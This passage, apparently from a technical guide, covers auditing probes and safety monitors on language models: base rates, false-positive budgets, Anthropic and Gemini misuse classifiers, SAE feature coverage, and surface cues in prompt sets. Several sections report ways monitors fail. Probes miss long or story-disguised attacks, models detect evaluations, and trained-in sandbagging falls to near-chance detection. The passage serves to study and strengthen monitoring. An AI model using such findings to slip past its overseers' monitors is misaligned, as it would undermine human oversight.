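The same reasoning helps in choosing between units. In 100,000 deployment passages, unit A (the running example) misses 10 of the 100 cases and raises 4,995 false alarms. Unit B, from the earlier comparison, misses 40 and raises about 100. A is better than B only if a miss is more than about 163 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 56 times as bad, having no monitor is better than using A.

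Saerens and his co-authors mention the min-max criterion for cases where the base rate is unknown. It picks the threshold that is best for the least favourable base rate. That base rate is rarely as low as one in a thousand passages, so the threshold may be a poor fit for monitoring a concept that rare. If a probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, and both kinds of error are weighted equally, the probe flags 16% of harmless traffic at this threshold.

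### Anthropic's monitors and benign traffic

Developers who run monitors on live traffic seldom derive a threshold from a base rate, because attackers determine how often attacks happen and can change it overnight. The harm of missing a request for help with a biological weapon is also very hard to compare with the harm of refusing a student's homework question. Developers therefore usually fix the false positive rate on benign traffic at a level that users or reviewers can tolerate, then try to catch as many attacks as possible at that level. They can also bound this rate without labels. Nearly all traffic is benign, so the share of ordinary traffic that a monitor flags is an upper limit on its false positive rate, give or take a negligible amount.

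*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of monitors that reuse a model's own activations, follows this approach. The researchers trained linear probes and other detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to extract information about building bioweapons. They measured the area under the ROC curve with false positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, rather than judging the results at an even split or by ordinary AUROC, which they consider unreliable for performance at low false positive rates. The range from 0.1% to 1% takes up half of that scale, but less than a hundredth of the horizontal axis in an ordinary AUROC.

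By this measure, a linear probe with a moving average over tokens, which needs almost no extra compute, did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the monitored model. Retraining only the monitored model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25% as much. Some of the test prompts came from red-teamers (people paid to find ways past safeguards) who had been attacking other classifiers, so the study doesn't show how well these monitors work against someone trying to fool them.

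The researchers also tried using a monitor that is cheap to run to decide which inputs a more expensive one should examine. The average cost per input is then c₁ + f₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second monitors on one input, and f₁ is the share of harmless inputs that the first passes to the second. The formula omits harmful inputs because the researchers assume they are a negligible part of real traffic.

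Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a production version of this design for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran it on live traffic for a month starting in December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. It needed about 40 times less computation than running a full classifier on every exchange.

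A false positive rate measured on one collection of benign text may not hold on another, as with the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues tested. Two earlier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Some of the WildChat flags may have been correct, so 0.1% may overstate the false positive rate. But an auditor who used it as the false positive rate in Rogan and Gladen's formula would get a negative base rate for both systems.

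*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's latest monitor of this kind, which uses Claude itself instead of a probe. Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after responding. This adds little compute because the computation for the conversation is already in memory. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it is not the true positive rate that the formulas above require. Even if it were, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 7%, which is reasonable for a first pass that ranks conversations for human review.

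### Checking the prior-shift assumption

Unlabelled deployment scores can reveal some violations of prior shift. Under prior shift, deployment scores follow a mixture of the audit set's score distributions for examples with and without the concept, with weights π and 1 − π. An auditor can estimate π, mix the two audit distributions in those proportions and compare the result with the deployment scores. If prior shift holds, any difference should be about as large as sampling error would produce. Lipton and colleagues describe a version that compares the activations themselves, or any summary of them.

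A simpler check is to repeat Rogan and Gladen's estimate at several thresholds, since the results should agree. Suppose deployment contains 100,000 passages, and the auditor has precisely measured one probe's error rates at a low threshold (A) and a high threshold (B).

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share expected at π = 0.001 | Share observed | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
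| Low threshold (A) | 0.90 | 0.050 | 5.09% | 6.00% | 1.2% |
| High threshold (B) | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 12, far more than sampling error can explain, so the check fails. The excess lies between the two thresholds. The most likely explanation is that deployment contains a kind of harmless text that gets middling scores and was missing from the audit set. Other signs of failure are a flagged share below the false positive rate and deployment scores in a range that neither class reached in the audit.

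Saerens and his co-authors propose a test of whether the base rate has changed between training and deployment. The test assumes prior shift, so it cannot check whether that assumption holds, although it is easy to mistake for such a check.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. If deployment includes a new type of harmless text whose scores are distributed like those of concept-present passages, the mixture still fits perfectly, but the estimated base rate is too high. The check also gives almost no information about the true positive rate of a rare concept. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even if every concept-present passage in deployment scored near zero, the distribution of all scores would change by at most 0.1%. To find out whether a probe still catches the concept, an auditor needs labelled positives from deployment, including some that the probe missed.

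## Leaving out rare concepts and rarely active units

Auditors often remove rare concepts and rarely active units, usually for good reasons, but no weighting can recover what was removed. A summary of the remaining data therefore describes only common concepts. Filters that keep the strongest links also bias the numbers.

### Filters in use

Some filters exclude rare concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested image features on pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute. The source dataset has 312 attributes. For each part of the bird, they selected the three most frequent attributes with the most confident labels, and the finished test covers 43. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and reported how well supervised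 probes do on the 4,096 most frequent. The 5% floor on class shares in the experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues has a similar effect.

Other filters apply to units. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts molecular structures, sampled 150 features, of which 141 passed a screen on how densely or sparsely they fire.

Audits leave out rarely active units mainly because finding enough examples of them requires searching a lot of text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how one standard benchmark explains and scores a feature. The procedure needs twelve separate windows of text around the feature's strongest activations and seven more around weaker ones. For a feature that fires once per million tokens, that means searching roughly 19 million tokens.

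Many rarely active features are also junk. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, more than half of the features had a firing frequency below 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of them fired. An auditor who kept them would count the same feature many times.

Even removing "dead" features filters by frequency. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and called a feature dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. They expect better training to reduce these shares, so most dead features are probably wasted capacity. But a feature for something that appears once in a billion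 tokens would also have a 99% chance of counting as dead.

### A coverage figure that describes a tenth of the list

Suppose an auditor has a list of 1,000 concepts and wants to know how many have a matching feature.

| | Concepts | With a matching feature | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Rare | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |

If an auditor starts with 1,000 concepts but requires 50 labelled examples of each, only the common concepts may have enough examples to be tested. If 100 concepts pass this filter and 90 of them have a matching feature, the auditor will report that 90% of concepts have one. That figure is correct for the 100 concepts tested, but it leaves out the other 900.

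If common concepts account for 95% of all concept occurrences in the text, then about 87% of occurrences involve a concept with a feature. The 90% figure is therefore a fair guide to how much of ordinary text the features describe, but a poor guide to whether a particular rare danger has a feature.

At a minimum, the auditor should say how many concepts the filter removed. Without any information about those 900, overall coverage could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Searching by hand for features that match a random sample of 50 would narrow this range. If the search found features for 10 of the 50, the 95% interval for coverage of the rare concepts would be 11% to 33%, which puts overall coverage between about 19% and 39%.

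Averages over units can hide missing concepts in the same way. The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested reached an F1 of about 0.88, averaged over the SAE's own features, each paired with the true feature it matched best. The SAE had 4,096 features, so at least 12,288 of the 16,384 true features never entered the average. (They made the SAE too small on purpose, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE can hold.)

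A frequency filter can also exclude the most frequently active features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* took its 150 features from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. An earlier comparison had used features from a high-frequency band, where almost none were clearly interpretable. The paper warns that its results on whether stable features are easier to interpret come from a band that the researchers chose when they already knew where stability helped.

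### Do rare concepts have features?

The 20% in the example is invented, but Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Although the model could list every London borough, their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model prompts that named the concept, took the five features that were most active on the last token, had the model write explanations of them, and asked a human rater whether any explanation identified that concept.

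They then compared this with how often each concept appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens.

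That rule comes from concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and it is hard to apply to deception. Text about people lying is common, and the researchers found features for it. A model's own lies are much rarer, and the researchers caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

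SAEs may miss rare features because they learn them more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the average training signal for a feature is proportional to the share of inputs on which it is active. Under plain gradient descent, if the most common feature is active on 1 input in 100 and the rarest on 1 in 10,000, the slowest part of the learning takes at least 100 times as long as the fastest. For frequencies that follow a power law, they calculate that Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, still leaves a gap of at least the square root of that ratio, or 10 here.

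The paper's own method compensates for frequency. On synthetic data, it detected the least frequent quarter of features better than the other SAEs tested, as measured by a separate "Rare F1" score. A feature can therefore be missing because of how the SAE was trained, even though the model may represent the concept well.

The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet reconstruction and single-feature probing scores were already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so an auditor relying on them would not notice the difference. Something that occurs once per million tokens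 would appear about five times in the smallest sample and 500 times in the reference's training data. Rarity is probably only part of the explanation, because features also vary between training runs, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports in its title.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training an SAE on text about a rare subject of interest. This makes the subject common during training, so an auditor would still have to measure the new feature's false positive rate on ordinary text.

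### Keeping only the strong links

Auditors also filter by the result itself. After measuring thousands of pairs of units and concepts, they naturally report those with the strongest links, some of which will be strong only by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. The unit's true positive rate is 50% in 900 of them and 90% in the other 100. The auditor keeps every pair in which the unit fired on at least 80% of the labelled positives. The binomial distribution gives these averages:

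| Labelled positives per concept | Pairs kept | Observed true positive rate | Actual true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 261 | 87% | 64% |
| 20 | 101 | 90% | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 90% |

With five positive examples of a concept, a mediocre unit passes 19% of the time. Because there are nine mediocre units for every good one, mediocre units make up almost two-thirds of the pairs kept. With 100 positive examples, they almost never pass. Testing the kept pairs on new positive examples would remove the bias, but an auditor who has five examples of a concept rarely has five more.

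Searching a whole SAE for the best match makes this much worse. Suppose 16,000 features are unrelated to the concept and fire independently on 5% of passages. With five positives, about 18 of these features would fire on three or more by chance, and there is a 38% chance that at least one would fire on four or more. With 100 positives, the highest count for any feature would be only about 16.

Klotz and colleagues saw this when they matched each attribute with the feature that had the highest F1. The scores rose with the number of features, even for an untrained SAE with random weights. They now subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. This correction is sensible for an average over many attributes, but it can't show whether the match for one rare attribute is genuine.

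### Rare cases left among the negatives

When an auditor drops a rare concept from the list of labels, the passages containing it stay in the audit set as concept-absent cases. If a unit correctly fires on these passages, the auditor counts those activations as false alarms.

An audit of misuse might label the common kinds and drop a rare one. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 passages, 100 contain a labelled kind of misuse and 50 contain the dropped kind. A unit that detects misuse very well fires on 90% of each group and on only 10 of the remaining passages.

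| | As the auditor counts it | With complete labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 of 145 | 135 of 145 |
| Precision | 62% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 0.055% | 0.010% |

The error falls mainly on the most precise units, as it did when labels were deleted in the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues. An auditor who ranks units by precision could therefore reject one for detecting misuse that the labels left out. In this example, reading the 55 apparent false alarms would take little work and would reveal the problem.

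### Three thousand clean negatives

If a unit's false positive rate is f, the chance that it never activates on n independent concept-absent passages is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of about 3/n. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, an auditor therefore needs about 3,000 concept-absent passages if there are no false alarms, 4,700 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two.

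These are minimums. A unit with a true firing rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of not firing on any of 3,000 negatives. The auditor needs about 20,000 negatives to have roughly a four in five chance of showing that this unit's rate is below 0.1%.

The negative set also has to exclude passages that contain the concept. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 deployment passages would contain about three real positives, so someone has to read every passage on which the unit fires. If the sample consists of 3,000 turns from only 100 conversations, it provides less evidence than 3,000 separate passages would, because turns in the same conversation resemble each other.

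Explanation scores are based on far fewer examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* scores each explanation on 100 sequences where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. An explanation that fits none of the second 100 could still fit up to 3% of all sequences where the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires on 0.1% of sequences, and all of those fit the explanation, its true positive rate (the share of sequences fitting the explanation on which it fires) could be as low as 3%. *SAEBench* (2025) uses only ten random sequences per feature, so an explanation that fits none of them could still fit up to 26% of sequences.

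The same arithmetic applies to positives. A unit has to fire on all 29 positives in a sample to show a true positive rate above 90%, and firing on all five in a smaller sample shows only that the rate is above 55%.

### Pooling and intervals instead of a cut-off

The case for filtering is that estimates from a few examples are mostly noise. If a unit fires on four of five positives, the 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from 28% to 99%. In a table of concepts sorted by observed rate, rare concepts would cluster at the top and bottom, because only they can easily reach 0% or 100% by chance. A minimum count is therefore reasonable for a ranking, and it also limits the winner's curse, but it is much harder to defend for a claim about coverage.

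An auditor can instead pool rare concepts. Sixty concepts with five positives each give 300 positives, enough to estimate the average true positive rate of their units to within about six percentage points, provided the auditor chose the units using other data. This average doesn't show how well a unit detects any single concept.

Partial pooling gives each concept its own estimate but pulls it towards the group's average:

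estimate = (x + mμ) / (n + m)

Here the unit fired on x of n positives, μ is the average rate over all pairs, and m is larger when the true rates vary less between pairs. In the winner's curse example, μ is 0.54 and m is about 16. For the 261 pairs kept with five positives, the estimates would average 62%, close to the actual 64%. The drawback is that an excellent unit with only five positives gets an estimate of about 65% even if it fired on all five.

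Reporting an interval for every pair avoids that problem because it doesn't assume that concepts resemble each other. In the same example, the exact 95% intervals of all 261 pairs would contain the true rate, though only because they are so wide. In general, intervals lose their coverage guarantee when an auditor shows only the pairs with the strongest measured links, so they belong in a table of every pair tested. For an audit of one rare, dangerous concept, an interval is the better choice, because pooling would make up for the missing data with evidence about other concepts.

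## Surface cues in curated prompt sets

When deployment data contains too few examples of a concept, auditors often write their own, generate them with a language model or take them from a benchmark. The examples without the concept usually come from a different source, such as ordinary chat logs. The two groups therefore also differ in layout, length, wording and topic, and a probe can score well by using any of these differences instead of the concept.

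### Why class weights do not help

In this invented audit set, most of the deceptive passages come from a role-play benchmark whose prompts all open with the same template, while most of the honest ones come from chat logs.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 450 | 50 |
| No template | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a template appears in 90% of the deceptive passages in a curated set and 10% of the non-deceptive ones. A probe that detects only the template then has a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90. Rebalancing or weighting the classes changes neither rate. If the template appears in 3% of both deceptive and non-deceptive passages in deployment, both rates fall to 3%, and a passage the probe flags is no more likely to be deceptive than any other.

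An auditor who knows which passages have the template can still correct for it by giving the 100 passages in the two small cells nine times the weight of the others. This makes the template equally common in both classes and lowers the template detector's AUROC to 0.50, but every estimate then depends heavily on those 100 passages. If every deceptive passage had the template and no honest one did, the small cells would be empty, which statisticians call a lack of *overlap*. Reweighting could not help then, because a template detector would produce the same classifications as a perfect deception detector.

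Training a probe does not favour the concept over the cue. Suppose deception shifts the activations by 1 along one axis, and the template shifts them by 3 along a perpendicular axis. If the template and deception always occur together in the audit set, a difference-of-means probe uses the direction (1, 3). Passages with both score 10 and passages with neither score 0, so the halfway threshold is 5. The probe then misclassifies an honest passage with the template, which scores 9, and a deceptive passage without it, which scores 1.

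*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifier probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### Neurons that mean different things in different datasets

Units not trained as probes have a similar problem, because their apparent meaning depends on which examples an auditor looks at. The two best-known demonstrations concern much older models.

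Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia started with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

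The annotators also found patterns for random directions about as often (82% of sets of ten top sentences) as for neurons (80%). Only 14% of randomly drawn sets had a pattern that both annotators saw. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in top sentences to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours that resemble each other.

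A link held in all four datasets for 1.9% of the tested pairs of neurons and tokens, meaning that the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. By chance, this would happen for about one in 13 million pairs. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed such a link, so most links found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

In the vision study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022, conference version 2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition model twice, using the same method on two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. According to the full list in the appendix, 69 of the 123 received very different labels (the main text gives 60). Neuron 239, for instance, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

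Some of these neurons may respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues think they don't, because only 7 of the 69 reached the method's threshold for both labels. But the method scores labels by intersection over union, which falls when a concept is rare, so a neuron could respond to both concepts and still miss the threshold for one. Neuron 239 scores 0.171 for horses on Pascal and 0.011 on ADE20k, and some of that gap could come from ADE20k having fewer horses.

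Their probe result is harder to explain away. They trained a probe for each of 32 concepts on each collection, and the probes worked reasonably well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pictures in the two collections differ a lot. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

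### Three kinds of reasoning or three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in language models in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They ran 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, representing deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, through the open model Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from one benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. The accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the three kinds separately, though many studies would treat it as evidence that it does.

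The researchers then used regression to remove everything from the activations that the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong. In these data the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same variable, so subtracting one also subtracts the other. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the kinds of reasoning perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence either way. Sahoo and colleagues also pushed the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, but the effect was not significantly larger than that of pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286). They used only 20 random directions for comparison, so the test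 could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

An auditor can separate a surface cue from a concept by adding the combinations of the two that the prompt set lacks. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat prompts, but only the benchmark questions had a rigid layout, so the probes could have learned the layout instead.

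Her design crosses context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual):

- *Evaluation, benchmark format*: questions from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- *Evaluation, casual format*: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.
- *Deployment, casual format*: users' opening prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
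- *Deployment, benchmark format*: ShareGPT prompts that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained logistic probes on the last-token activations of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe on only the first and third groups, as in earlier work, after matching their prompt lengths. She trained the paired probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

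| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications tracked format almost perfectly, regardless of context. Results were similar at the other layers Devbunova reports. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without changing their structure, left nearly all of them classified as deployment, so the cue was the layout rather than formal language. She concludes that the accuracy of such probes may reflect layout, but doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

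She also concludes from the paired probe's success that it recovered a real context signal. The result does show that a linear probe can separate the two contexts when format no longer predicts the label, but the source of the prompts still predicts it. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, neither evaluation group does, and a random split puts the same sources in training and test. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote prompts in only one group, so its style predicts the deployment label among prompts in benchmark format. The 100% on dialogue lines is weak evidence too, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, and the probe may just have learned to recognise MuTual.

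Two later studies give some reason to think that probes detect more than format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four groups of prompts to study 37 open models. When models were asked whether a prompt was a test, the best AUROC was only 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. The models' own answers therefore seem to depend largely on format. Probes did much better on another dataset, where their AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above after the prompts were rewritten. But rewriting a prompt changes its wording and keeps its subject, so a probe that had learned the subject would also have kept a high AUROC.

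Nayan and colleagues also pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction at three layers. This shifted the success rate of harmful requests up or down by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. The evaluation direction therefore affects the model's behavior, but a direction for exam-like layout might too. In a small exploratory test on Gemma-3-1B, most of the SAE features that differed strongly between the contexts were about formatting.

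Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe without benchmark questions. They used 16 pairs of prompts in which one version tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the probe's direction on real user prompts and questions from an honesty benchmark. In all six models, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though it was below 0.5 at some layers. The probe can't have picked up benchmark layout in training, so this is better evidence of a context signal than the paired probe's near-perfect scores. It isn't conclusive, because the test prompts still came from two different sources and the best layer is a favourable choice.

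### When the text gives the answer away

Sometimes the cue is an explicit statement of the behaviour. If an auditor produces examples of sandbagging by telling the model in its system prompt to underperform, a probe can identify those examples by detecting the instruction. Its success is then weak evidence that it can detect sandbagging that the text does not reveal.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, measures the effect for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, cut AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 without filtering, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89 without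 filtering. Training a behaviour into a model may also change how the model represents it, so the missing text may not account for the whole drop.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words, which means the probes scored the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine out of ten pairs. This could happen if the harmless prompts kept some alarming words after the malicious ones had lost theirs. As a remedy, the paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, which helped in a preliminary pilot.

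Removing text is not always possible, and Mendi and Bent used two other controls in *Why2Speak*. They tested whether their model's choice to speak or stay silent was set before it began to reason. Many of the moments that called for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe on the mixed data could succeed by recognising the type of conversation. To control for this, they tested within families of similar scenarios and compared the probe with a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

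| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 |
| Activations after reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 |

Before the model began reasoning, its activations gave hardly any advantage over the words alone. Without the text-only baseline, readers might have taken the probe's score of 0.664 as weak evidence of an early decision. The same baseline can also support a finding, as it did in a version of the model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, where a probe at the same position reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the words alone.

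These results apply to short reconstructed contexts. A probe trained on those contexts performed near chance on complete conversations. Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal in complete conversations before reasoning began, and the words could not explain it.

### Gemini probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested them on kinds of data missing from training, and input length was the main difficulty.

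| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts, short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions, multi-turn conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, jailbreaks, automated red-teaming | No | No | Yes |

Even in the first row, the ordinary user traffic came from one Google product for training and another for validation and testing. None of the validation prompts were about coding, while all of the test prompts were.

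The researchers made the long ordinary prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. They built the long attacks in a similar way. Some probes that worked on short prompts failed badly on the long ones.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
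| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Much of this follows from how token scores are combined. In a mean over 900,000 tokens, a 50-token attack has a weight of 1 in 18,000, so its signal nearly disappears. Taking the maximum instead causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The validation data contained no long prompts, so they could not have revealed either problem.

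Combining tokens in a better way and training on long prompts fixed most of the problem. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average, so a short attack isn't diluted and a single odd token matters less. Training on long prompts worked about equally well but took 22 times as much compute. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error further, though with wide error bars. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best helped only slightly.

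Other changes in the data still caused errors. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, and 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. The long prompts are also synthetic, so the low error rates in the last two rows may not hold for real long conversations.

### Defences and their costs

*Matched pairs* address the problem by making cues appear equally often with and without the concept, so that the cues can't predict the label. They take work to write, and the rewriting can introduce new cues. In Devbunova's first batch, some rewritten prompts contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Passing both classes through the same rewriting step is a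 sensible precaution to keep any cues it adds from correlating with the label.

Matching also changes the population. The median ShareGPT prompt had 113 characters and the median benchmark question had 248, so matching their lengths meant choosing unusually long user prompts. Devbunova also had to drop prompts that would not fit a benchmark template. The resulting set is good for testing what a probe responds to, but a false positive rate measured on it does not apply to ordinary traffic. An auditor needs a separate, unmatched sample to estimate that rate.

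A *text-only baseline* takes much less work, because it only requires training a second classifier on the same labels and the same split. Its result depends on how good that classifier is. One that counts words, like Mendi and Bent's, could miss a cue in the layout and make the probe look better than it is. If the concept is plainly visible in the text, as toxicity is, a strong text classifier may equal even a probe that has learned exactly the right thing. A tie therefore shows that the activations added nothing measurable, but not that the probe is reading a cue.

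*Held-out sources* test whether a probe works on data from somewhere new. The effective sample size is the number of sources, however many prompts each contains. Even if a probe succeeds on five new sources drawn at random from those that matter, it could still fail on as many as 45% of the sources that matter. New sources can also contain the same surface cue as the original ones. Devbunova points out that earlier probes for evaluation awareness worked on other datasets, but those datasets rarely separated evaluation from benchmark format.

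None of these defences deals with a model that recognises the curated prompts as artificial and processes them differently. Nayan and colleagues found that framing alone changes behaviour. Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it instead said that the situation was real, so expecting a test does not fully explain the drop. If framing also changes how strongly a unit responds to the concept, a matched pair will measure the response under test conditions, because both of its prompts are test prompts.

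## Removing ambiguous cases and choosing easy negatives

Matched pairs and held-out sources help show whether a probe responds to the concept, but a probe can pass both tests when all the examples are easy. Auditors often discard passages with unclear labels and compare the remaining positives with text unrelated to the concept. Both choices make the classes easier to tell apart. They raise the true positive rate, the AUROC and the odds ratio or lower the false positive rate, so even statistics that rebalancing doesn't change can look too favorable. Medical researchers use the term *spectrum effect* for the change in measured accuracy when test cases are clearer or harder than those in practice.

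### Deleting the middle of two bell curves

Suppose a probe's scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for passages without the concept and on 2 for passages with it. The probe fires above 1, where the curves cross. The auditor then deletes every passage scoring in a band around 1.

| | All passages | Without scores from 0.5 to 1.5 | Without scores from 0 to 2 |
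|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each class deleted | 0% | 24% | 48% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
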